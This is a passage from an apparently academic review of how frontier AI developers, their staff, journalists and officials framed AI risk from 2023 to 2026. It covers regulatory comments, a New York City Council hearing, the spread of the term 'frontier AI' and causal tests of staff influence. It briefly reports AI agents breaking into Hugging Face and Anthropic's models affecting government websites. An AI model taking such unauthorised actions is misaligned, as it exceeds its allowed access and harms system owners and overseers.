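The 64.1 per cent figure is also exploratory and based on only 117 citations. If a handful of companies made most of those citations, as the concentration among the 38 suggests, one company's habits could explain much of the result. Preprints are common in AI. They made up 41.9 per cent of all research citations in the comments, and 43.5 per cent of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. An agency that ignored preprints would often be working from old research.

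### Why the authors doubt information capture

Companies' public comments contained less technical evidence than other commenters' did. Tran and colleagues would expect them to contain more if companies were achieving information capture, in the narrow sense, through these comments, so they found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to capture.

This finding challenges the assumption that industry sends every agency large amounts of science. But citations are an imperfect measure of how hard a document is to check. An official can look up a published article, whereas a developer's account of how its unreleased model behaved in a test may have no references and be impossible to verify. The study also left out supplementary attachments, such as research papers and reports, to focus on what commenters cited directly. A company trying to overwhelm a small office with documents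 would put many of them in those attachments.

Trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies send informal comments and the associations that represent them make the legal case. A regulator might then receive a lot of evidence from an industry even if its individual companies cite very little.

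Tran and colleagues qualify their claim with the word "alone" because they think industry has an "enormous advantage" in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. They cite Leach on testimony, but her witness list only partly supports this, since it includes just two or three current staff of frontier developers. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the evidence had any effect, because many of the dockets never led to a rule.

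The researchers also describe commenters in terms borrowed from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, while an honest broker tries to widen the range of options. In their reading, businesses behaved as issue advocates, and civil society organisations, which cited every kind of source more often, behaved as honest brokers. The evidence for this is thin. A campaign group can cite many sources that all support the same ban, and the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported.

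The main difficulty in determining what frontier developers say is that the business category includes companies from every sector. If five developers had each commented once on all 40 dockets, they would have written 200 of the 709 business comments, or 28 per cent, and they probably commented far less often. The figure of 4.0 citations could therefore be quite wrong for OpenAI or Google.

### Current and former staff in New York

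On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned both current and former employees of frontier developers. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that the council was considering ten bills on AI. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Google and Meta also sent policy staff. The former employees were Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had resigned the month before; Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI; and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind.

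Entman's four parts of a frame help to locate where the two groups differed.

| | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Getting AI wrong has "real consequences" for people and institutions (Graham) | Humanity may lose control of AI, possibly ending in extinction (Coxon) |
| Cause | None in the press accounts | Companies that move fast and fix things later (Coxon) |
| Judgement | Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable (Dwyer) | The industry is "extremely reckless" (Coxon) |
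| Remedy | "Smart regulation" (Graham); a comprehensive federal framework (Google's Alice Friend) | Slower development (Coxon and Kokotajlo) and more transparency (Kokotajlo) |

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst case. According to KSAT, Dwyer said, "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the reply "flippant at best", and none of the four companies gave a figure. Among the former staff, however, Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control, and Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

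Dwyer's reply was better than Menin allowed. If all those chances are too high, a developer should not train the model, whichever of them is right. Dwyer said that OpenAI should train only models for which it could make an "extremely strong case" that people can control them. But if 1 per cent is too high, the council needs some way of knowing that the risk is lower, and a company that can't estimate the chance will have trouble making the case Dwyer described.

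The hearing doesn't establish that people speak frankly about extinction once they leave a developer, because the witnesses differed in more than their employment. All three former employees had been researchers, while three of the four company witnesses worked in policy. Graham and Coxon are the closest match, as both have worked for Anthropic and have technical backgrounds. Graham, who could lose his job over what he said, sounded much less alarmed than Coxon, but they are only one pair.

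The former staff were not a random sample of people who have left AI companies, either. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* notes that Coxon testified at the request of Menin, who wants the council to pass the bills. Kokotajlo and Turner appeared under subpoena, a legal order to testify. A researcher who had left OpenAI for a better salary and thought its safety work was good would have been less likely to be called.

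Meta agreed to attend the hearing, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. The witnesses spoke under oath, and Menin also asked about legal liability when AI causes serious harm. A company lawyer would probably advise a witness in those conditions not to name any probability of disaster, whatever the witness believed.

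The choice of company witness may have mattered even more. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman and Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned the Security Council of dangers to humanity, and both had said that AI development should slow down. If they had gone to New York instead of Dwyer and Graham, current and former staff might have agreed on most of the problem and part of the remedy. They would probably still have disagreed about the cause, since Coxon and Kokotajlo blame the way the companies work.

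Menin also asked how the country should balance AI development against the race with China, the theme that Leach had found in the Senate. Turner said China was "not our only potential adversary", because American companies might be building another in the form of AI that does not share human aims. A coder who searched the transcript for "China" and "adversary" could easily group him with an executive asking for lighter rules, although he was using the language of national competition to argue the opposite.

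At the hearing, the city's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest and why, according to a press release (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). The question deserves wider use because witnesses have to name a rule they oppose, whereas most can say they support sensible regulation. A committee could ask academics and campaigners the same question in the same words.

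### What developers' staff think in private

Even a perfect comparison of briefings would show only what people say on someone else's behalf. An anonymous survey could come closer to what they believe, because everyone would answer the same questions and have less reason to follow their company's line. The survey would have to record which respondents work for frontier developers, since dividing them only into industry and academia would not be enough.

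Suppose 1,000 AI researchers answer a survey and 300 of them work in industry, including 40 at frontier developers. If half of the 40 say that extinction is a serious risk, the true share among developers' researchers could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent, given the usual margin of error. If the survey reported only the industry average, that figure would mostly reflect the other 260 people. Developers' staff may also be less willing to answer, particularly if they doubt that the survey is anonymous.

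A difference in such a survey could arise because working at a developer changes what people think about risk, or because people with certain views are more likely to take the job. Someone who considers AI extremely dangerous might join Anthropic to work on safety, or might refuse to work for any developer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again a few years later.

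Developers' briefings would be easier to study, and the material is already public. Leach, Carvão and colleagues, and Tran and colleagues all report results for broad industry or business categories. None isolates frontier developers or compares how they and others describe the dangers of AI. A researcher could take the developers' answers to the White House's 2025 request and match each with answers of similar length from university AI researchers, campaign groups and other companies. Two coders who were not told who wrote each answer could then record the problem, cause, judgement and remedy in it. Hiding the writers' identities would be the difficult part, since a submission that describes its author's own models is easy to recognise.

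## Tracing a framing between the press, scholars and government

Leach found senators and company witnesses saying similar things, but her quotations could not establish who took the ideas from whom. To find out, a researcher has to trace the wording through dated documents and look for signs that one writer took it from another.

### How one warning becomes many

Journalists, scholars and officials get much of their material from each other. Reporters write about new papers and open letters, especially if well-known people have signed them. Officials read the coverage, invite the people named in it to hearings and mention their warnings in speeches. Reporters cover the speeches, and scholars cite them at the start of new papers to show that governments take the subject seriously.

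Suppose four scientists publish a paper warning of a new danger from AI, and ten newspapers report it. A committee invites one of the scientists to a hearing, a minister mentions the warning in a speech, and five newspapers report the speech. Over the next year, 20 scholars cite the paper. A search for the warning will now find 38 documents by journalists, scholars and officials, but only the scientists' paper contains any evidence. The other 37 show that people paid attention to the warning, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

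*Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review, describes part of this circle in Washington in May 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at an event that two congressmen co-hosted to educate their colleagues about AI, which included a live demonstration of ChatGPT. He then testified to the Senate, where Senator John Kennedy asked him to "tell us what rules to implement". The essay argues that executives gain "narrative power" in this way, because officials and reporters treat them as impartial experts even though the executives are selling a product. These examples are telling but hand-picked. The essay also claims that coverage of that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain was almost entirely about chief executives, but gives no count of articles.

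### How to trace a phrase

Tracing works best with a phrase that few people would come up with by themselves. "The risk of extinction from AI" is a much better choice than "AI safety", which is too common to be useful. A wrong figure is better still, since two writers are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

The next step is to find the framing's earliest use, which requires searching several archives because each covers only some kinds of text. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and cites an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries without peer review dominate the debate. A researcher who searched only academic databases would miss the origin of many phrases used in the debate.

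The researcher then lists each later use with its date, the speaker and the speaker's employer at the time. Publication dates can mislead, because authors often circulate a draft for months before publishing it, and an official may see it then. For each pair of texts, the researcher looks for a citation, a quotation, a meeting or a person who worked on both, and finally for an older text that both writers could have used.

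| Link between two texts | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The later writer quotes the earlier text and credits it | The writer knew the earlier text | The writer had already decided and wanted support |
| Both contain the same unusual wording, with no credit | One writer copied, perhaps through a third text | Both copied someone else |
| The same person worked on both | That person brought the words along | A colleague or employer chose them |
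| Both make the same point in different words | Very little | The idea was already common |

Footnotes don't reliably show which sources a writer used. *From Evidence to Impact*, a study of medical guidelines on diabetes, reports that "hidden citations", where the text credits research without a formal reference, are pervasive. So are "token citations", where the text includes a reference but doesn't credit the research. If AI policy is similar, an official may use a company's paper without citing it, or cite a professor's paper that had no effect on the decision.

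### The term "frontier AI"

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wrote about "what we term 'frontier AI' models". They defined these as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They wanted safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were building, and possibly licences.

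Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an employer and two listed Google DeepMind, so frontier developers' staff made up 25 per cent. The share rises to 38 per cent if a coder adds the authors from Microsoft and from Cohere's research lab, and one who had worked as a contractor for OpenAI. Developers' staff were more prominent at the top of the list, where they were three of the six lead authors. The acknowledgements also thank Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for feedback or ideas. (Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim in the paper.)

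The expression was older than the paper. Nerlich (2023), who studies the language of science, searched the academic database Scopus that October and found only nine articles containing it. The earliest, written by Chinese researchers in 2019, was about healthcare and seems to have used the expression to mean cutting-edge medical AI rather than models that could threaten the public. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) dates the term's use for the models behind chatbots to as early as 2018.

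The British government also used similar language before the paper came out. On 7 June 2023 it announced that it would host a summit on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The paper therefore can't have prompted the summit unless officials had seen a draft, which is possible because its authors discussed one at a workshop.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2023 | British government | Announced a summit on AI risks, including those of "frontier systems" |
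| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Defined "frontier AI" models as potentially dangerous |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Announced the Frontier Model Forum |
| September 2023 | British government | Renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November 2023 | British government | Held the summit at Bletchley Park |

The definitions are more informative than the dates. Anderljung and colleagues had included danger in their definition. When the four companies launched their Forum, they defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the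 day. The government's wording is much closer to the companies' definition than to the paper's, which is the best sign that developers' language reached officials. The companies published first, but they were in contact with the government that summer, so an official could have suggested the wording to them.

The vocabulary may also have spread when people changed jobs. Jade Leung, one of the paper's lead authors, later left OpenAI to work for the British government's AI Safety Institute, a connection that a citation search would not find.

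Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh objected to the term in a 2024 paper, *The harms of terminology*. She argued that people who promote concern about existential risk had coined it in mid-2023 and campaigned successfully for the government to adopt it. In her view, the term draws attention to hypothetical dangers and gives a new name to models that already do harm. The speed of the change fits her account, but the earlier uses don't fit her claim that these people coined the term. The essay on Schneier on Security objects to the metaphor itself, because Americans used the idea of a frontier to justify land grabs and exploitation, and it could excuse similar behaviour in AI.

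The term "frontier AI" has a practical use, because anyone who wants to put duties on only the most capable models needs a name for them. A forum post, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, recommends it for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not cover only those. Anderljung and colleagues say they avoided "general-purpose AI" because EU legislators were using it for a wider class of systems.

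The EU kept its own term. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that "general-purpose AI" became a cornerstone of the EU's AI Act, while "frontier AI" was central to the British summit. The same developers were trying to persuade officials in both places, so their use of a term was clearly not enough to get it adopted. EU legislators already had "general-purpose AI" in their drafts, and a new term probably spreads more easily where officials haven't yet chosen one. The paper's remedies were also adopted less readily than its vocabulary. Britain adopted "frontier AI" without introducing licences for it.

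By July 2024 the term had returned to scholarly writing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, cites both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the guidance that the British government published for the summit. Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett worked on both papers, so the citation to *Frontier AI Regulation* is to their own earlier work.

### The extinction statement

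On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with several hundred signatures. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio. Geoffrey Hinton was listed with his University of Toronto title, but he had left Google only weeks earlier, so he counts as both an academic and former staff.

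In Entman's terms, the sentence identifies a problem but includes no cause, no blame and no remedy beyond making the problem a priority. People who disagreed about what to do could therefore sign it together.

On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She credited it to AI developers, academics and experts. Bareis and colleagues cite her speech as a sign that the extinction narrative was influencing policy. An attributed quotation is the strongest kind of link in the table above. It shows that the statement reached her, but she may have chosen it to support plans she already had. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement.

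The Commission's language did change between 2021 and the speech. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that a 2021 Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. He attributes the change to AI executives, and thinks their warnings served their companies by drawing attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause also appeared in that period, and any of them could have put the subject on her agenda.

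Later accounts of the statement disagree about whose warning it was. Kayser-Bril writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published it, which leaves out the academics and the Center for AI Safety. Bareis and colleagues correctly name the Center, but their footnote combines the statement's signatories with those of the pause letter. It lists Altman and Elon Musk together, although Altman signed only the statement and Musk only the letter. A coder who relied on Kayser-Bril would classify the warning as a company text, and one who relied on the footnote might think that Altman had called for a pause. The original list of signatures is a better source for coding the statement.

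Bareis and colleagues also connect the narrative to the broader Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The link here is the Center for AI Safety, which helped to draft the bill, rather than a particular phrase. Altman had signed the Center's statement, but OpenAI opposed the bill, so the company and the non-profit disagreed on a remedy even though they agreed on the problem.

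The fear behind the statement is much older. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, which documented growing concern about losing control of AI. Fast and Horvitz published it in 2017, long before ChatGPT. Someone who found the same fear in a company blog and a minister's speech in 2023 could not assume that the minister got it from the company. (Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, was also one of the 24 authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*.)

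### Separate voices from one community

People who never cite each other may still have learned their ideas in the same community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe the people who work on extreme risks from AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future.

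Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Money also helped it grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, made grants to many of the community's organisations and members. Within a year the exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community carried on.

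To show how ideas spread, the researchers imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, with a student group. She takes a job at a technology company building language models, and in her spare time she still reads the community's papers on making them safer. Suppose two friends from the group go to work for a ministry and a university. If all three later use the same phrase, a researcher coding their statements by sector will record agreement between industry, government and academia, even though the phrase may have come from one forum post. An academic database might not contain that post, because researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

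The student in the example already held her views when she joined the company, which complicates the idea that developers' staff spread a company line. A community can also be right about something its members learned together, as doctors from the same medical school can all be right about a disease. But their shared background changes how much weight their agreement deserves. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community's practices but do not measure how many of its phrases reached officials.

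### Counting citations in bulk

Software lets researchers follow thousands of documents at once, but readers may misunderstand what the researchers counted. Tran and colleagues found that 41.9 per cent of the research citations in comments to US agencies were to preprints. They write that this rate "tracks nearly identically" with a result by Suh and Byrne, which they describe as a rise in the citation of preprints in AI policy documents from 5 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. If that description were right, research without peer review, including much of what developers publish, would be reaching governments far more often than it used to.

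The figures appear to describe academic papers instead. For an earlier version of the study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "AI" and "policy". They say they did not focus on official policy documents or government publications. Their tables for the United States, Europe and South Korea together give 3.7 per cent in 2015 and 38.5 per cent in 2024, close to the figures Tran and colleagues quote.

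Tran and colleagues also compared different units. Suh and colleagues counted papers that cited at least one preprint from the server arXiv, whereas the 41.9 per cent is a share of citations. If four out of ten papers each cite one preprint, and all ten have 50 references, the preprint rate is 40 per cent by the first measure and 0.8 per cent by the second.

The search terms may also have picked up papers that had nothing to do with government, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Suh and colleagues didn't record who wrote the preprints, so their data can't show whether developers' research spread faster than anyone else's. In the United States, the share of papers citing a preprint fell from 50.4 per cent in 2023 to 37.8 per cent in 2024, which a comparison of only the first and last years would not show.

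Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking*, collected policy documents, nearly 10,000 of them about AI, with more than 1.6 million links to research articles. They classified the links by whether the influence was direct or indirect and whether it had a reinforcement effect. Indirect influence was important, and international organisations were key intermediaries. For example, a ministry might cite a report from an international organisation that in turn cites a company's paper, so someone who checked only the ministry's footnotes would miss the company. American research supported policy at home and abroad, while research from EU countries mainly served the EU and international organisations.

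News coverage may affect which research officials cite. In *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, Dorta-González (2025) analysed nearly 150,000 research articles on many policy topics. Citations by other scholars were the strongest predictor of citations in policy documents, but articles mentioned in news and blogs also tended to have more policy citations. This pattern could arise because journalists, scholars and officials reinforce one another, or because all three notice the same good papers. The study isn't about AI, and it doesn't examine whether officials in turn influence the press.

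### Who led the debate in Sweden

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading newspapers to find out who led the Swedish debate on AI. They found 318 articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were actually about it. Three researchers divided up the 74 articles and coded each as arguing mainly about a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, or a long-term one, such as human extinction, or as having no central argument about risk.

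Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Mixed teams from companies and universities wrote the other four. Only 11 articles were about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of them, mixed teams two and people from companies one. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none.

The table with these results has an error. For every group except academics, the sum of the articles across risk types differs from the group's total by one or two. Small differences between groups therefore mean little, but the error is too small to explain the academics' lead.

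That lead depended on very few people. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote any. A reader of several newspapers might have overestimated how many Swedish academics were worried about extinction. One of the study's researchers had written two of the 74 articles, which she disclosed, and she left the coding of those two to the others.

The study does not support the idea that company staff brought the extinction framing to Sweden's opinion pages, although its company category is not limited to frontier developers. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians led the debate, but this finding covers only opinion pages, where editors choose what to print. They describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI, but did not analyse its debates or motions. They would have needed dated records from both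 newspapers and politicians to learn which prompted the other. They cite British research that found the national media tended to lead on an issue, while politicians and the media also influenced each other.

### Measuring all three groups together

No study discussed here traces a framing of AI risk through the press, scholarship and government on a single scale. Anthis and colleagues observe that large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still fairly scarce. Two recent papers come closest. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) applied one coding scheme to news, university press material and social media, and found that posts on TikTok and Reddit were less likely to mention risks. But it covered only language models in healthcare and doesn't appear to have included government documents. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the narratives of people who fear extinction, people who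 want faster development and critical scholars, using one founding text for each group. It shows how the narratives differ but not who adopted them.

A full study would collect news articles, papers (including preprints and blogs) and government documents from the same period, and record the date, employer and type of link for every use of a chosen phrase. The choice of phrase matters as much as the coding, because a researcher who traces only successes, such as "frontier AI" and the extinction statement, will overestimate how easily developers spread their language. Suppose developers and academics each launch 50 phrases, and officials adopt two from each group. The developers' two would make good case studies of company influence, even though academics had done just as well and 48 of the developers' phrases had failed.

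Researchers can avoid studying only the phrases that caught on by choosing phrases before anyone knows whether they will. The Security Council briefing of September 2026 would be a suitable place to start. Altman's warning about losing control and Bengio's criticism of the companies' race reached the same audience on the same day, so a researcher could track which one journalists, scholars and officials later repeat.

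## Testing whether staff or events changed the debate

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 people who work at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter warning that the world might need to buy time to deal with the risks of AI. Six weeks later, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action. The staff may have persuaded them, but newspapers had also reported in the week before the letter that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that news could have alarmed legislators who had never heard of the letter.

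A researcher who traces a phrase through dated documents can show that staff used it before legislators did, but not what legislators would have said if staff had kept quiet.

### Three explanations for the same words

Suppose a senator meets a researcher from a frontier developer and a month later gives a speech about losing control of AI. The researcher may have persuaded her. They may both have reacted to the same event, such as a break-in by AI agents. Or she may have held this view for years and invited the researcher as an expert who could back her up.

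| Explanation | What she said before the meeting | What colleagues who met no staff did | How the meeting came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Little about losing control, or the opposite | Changed their views less than she did | Either side could have asked |
| Shared events | Little, until the event | Changed about as much as she did | Either side could have asked |
| Selection | Much the same as afterwards | Could have gone either way | She chose someone whose views she knew |

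Comparing many legislators works better than studying a single case. Suppose developers' staff brief ten legislators and have no contact with ten others. Before the briefings, two in each group want binding rules for AI. Afterwards, seven of the briefed legislators and five of the others do. Support rose by five in the briefed group and by three in the other, so the briefings probably account for only two of the five. If seven of the briefed legislators had wanted binding rules from the start, support in that group would not have changed.

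Even this comparison has a weakness, because legislators who agree to a briefing may be easier to persuade than those who don't. If more legislators wanted a briefing than the staff had time for, the organisers could draw lots to decide who got one, and those chosen would then differ from the rest only by chance. None of the studies of AI policy discussed here has done this.

### From the letter to the White House accord

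CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Meta executives and OpenAI researchers were among those who signed the letter. The passages it quotes are milder than its headline. The letter said society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacked the tools to pace frontier development deliberately. Sam Altman of OpenAI did not sign, but told reporters in Washington that he agreed with many of the letter's principles.

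The number of signatures grew, and the description of the signatories changed. In mid-September, Sanger and Volz wrote of more than 1,300 "computer scientists" in their *New York Times* report *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. They apparently meant the same letter, but a reader could take it for a warning from academics.

Congress reacted more visibly to a single former employee. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had worked there for only four months and gave up his shares when he left. Several current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed him publicly.

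Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee. But the Republican leaders of both chambers gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four more days of business before the November elections.

Donald Trump did not change his position. When a reporter asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none and that he worried about losing the AI race. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Two days later Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership"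 with the companies, as Gold and Wu report. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI on 15 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a briefing with experts for the next day.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report, describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation. Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

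### October to early December

The executives' warnings annoyed some of the people they were meant to convince. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported on 24 October that legislators and White House advisers now saw AI leaders as a political liability. According to Curi, officials complained that the executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, had written to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

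But the four legislators she quotes by name had different complaints. Only Moreno objected to the alarm itself. Senator John Curtis thought the industry explained the value of its products badly. Representative Ro Khanna objected to billionaires deciding what risks the world should accept, and Senator Chris Murphy objected to their money and their closeness to Trump. Khanna and Murphy, both Democrats, could hold these views and still agree with the executives' warnings.

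Anthropic had also lost trust over its conduct. Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. It then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed overriding them. One of its senior policy staff later retreated from parts of the bill.

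By early December the Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and the accord was still voluntary. Several AI bills and drafts were circulating, some with support from both parties. They included proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. But WPXI reports no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

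Attention to AI risk rose considerably in those months, as the briefings, investigations and draft bills show, but federal law on frontier AI did not change. The administration took one modest step through its new Super Intelligence Force, which Curi reports was developing a process for companies to report incidents, with Anthropic's help.

Staff may have had more effect on their own employers. Carson (2026) writes in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that Amodei and Altman agreed in September to give independent evaluators continuing access to their companies, much like an employee's. *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian news site's summary of an Axios report, says that researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with legislators in several states. The researchers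 have leverage because the companies can't easily replace them. This account is second-hand, but it is plausible that staff influence policy through their employers, and a study that looked only for staff who met legislators would miss that influence.

### Why the break-in confounds the letter

The break-in at Hugging Face may be a confounder, which is something that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. It may have prompted people to sign the letter and separately alarmed Congress. If it did both, Congress would have become more worried after the letter even if nobody there had read it.

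A hypothetical survey shows why it is difficult to test whether staff or events changed the debate. The figures are the percentages of people who would support licences for frontier developers, depending on what they have heard.

| | No warning from staff | Warning from staff |
|---|---|---|
| Have not heard of the break-in | 40% | 43% |
| Have heard of the break-in | 50% | 58% |

In the table, the warning adds three percentage points for people who don't know about the break-in and eight for people who do. In July 2026, people who followed the news closely moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right within about a week. A pollster who surveyed them in June and August would find a rise of 18 points but could not tell how much of it came from the letter. Real polls provide even less evidence. WPXI cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too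 fast", but AP-NORC conducted the poll in September, after both the break-in and the letter, so that figure alone can't show a change.

The executives connected their warnings to the break-in. CBS News quotes Altman calling it an "extremely sci-fi cyber incident" and saying that developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare. Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says that Amodei cited the break-in as one reason to slow down. So the event may have persuaded the executives, who then helped to persuade others of its importance. The letter's drafting history would help to test this. If the organisers were already collecting signatures in June, the break-in can't have been their reason for starting, although it may still explain why people listened.

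Past warnings offer some comparison, because developers' staff had said much the same before without any break-in, most prominently in the extinction statement of May 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that the public's online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low afterwards, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that events drive public interest more than warnings do. It is weaker evidence about officials, since the president of the European Commission quoted the extinction statement within four months, when hardly anyone was searching for the subject.

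Some legislators also believe that events move Congress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told AP. In the week Coxon resigned, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in.

Coxon's resignation is better evidence for persuasion than the letter. When he resigned, the break-in was nearly two months old, and the detailed reports on it were about two weeks old. Members of Congress began issuing a burst of statements just after his post, and Solender describes the statements as a response to it. Without the post, most of those members would probably not have spoken out that week. But the break-in may have made them more willing to believe him, and with an election two months away, Democrats had a reason to attack Republicans for inaction. Congress is also normally in recess for most of August, so some of the statements may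 have been a delayed reaction to the summer's events that coincided with his resignation.

A statement made after Coxon's post doesn't show that the speaker had changed their mind, either. Representative Ted Lieu responded by promoting a bill he had written with a Republican colleague to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, but he was already one of the House's most vocal supporters of AI regulation. Sanders had announced legislation to pause advanced AI before he held his briefing, so the experts he invited can't have given him the idea. Both men more likely took up warnings they already agreed with than were persuaded by them. Members who had never shown an interest in AI would be a better test, particularly if they later voted for a bill that their party's leaders opposed.

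The warnings may also have put some people off. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same legislator supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would spare their staff from having to learn about the subject. A researcher who counted support for the committee as agreement with Coxon would misclassify this legislator.

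### Counting signs of capture

Birhane and colleagues recorded how often company influence appears in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms, in five categories, through which companies can capture regulation. These include lobbying, private meetings, political donations, hyping technology, playing down its harms and disregarding existing laws. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

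The researchers state that their study is descriptive and "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that it can't show whether any mechanism affected a regulation. They are less careful in their summary for the public, where they say they mapped the industry's "growing and outsized influence" and cite the 249 instances as support. They also say there that all 100 articles came from the periods around four major AI policy events, although they selected only 75 that way.

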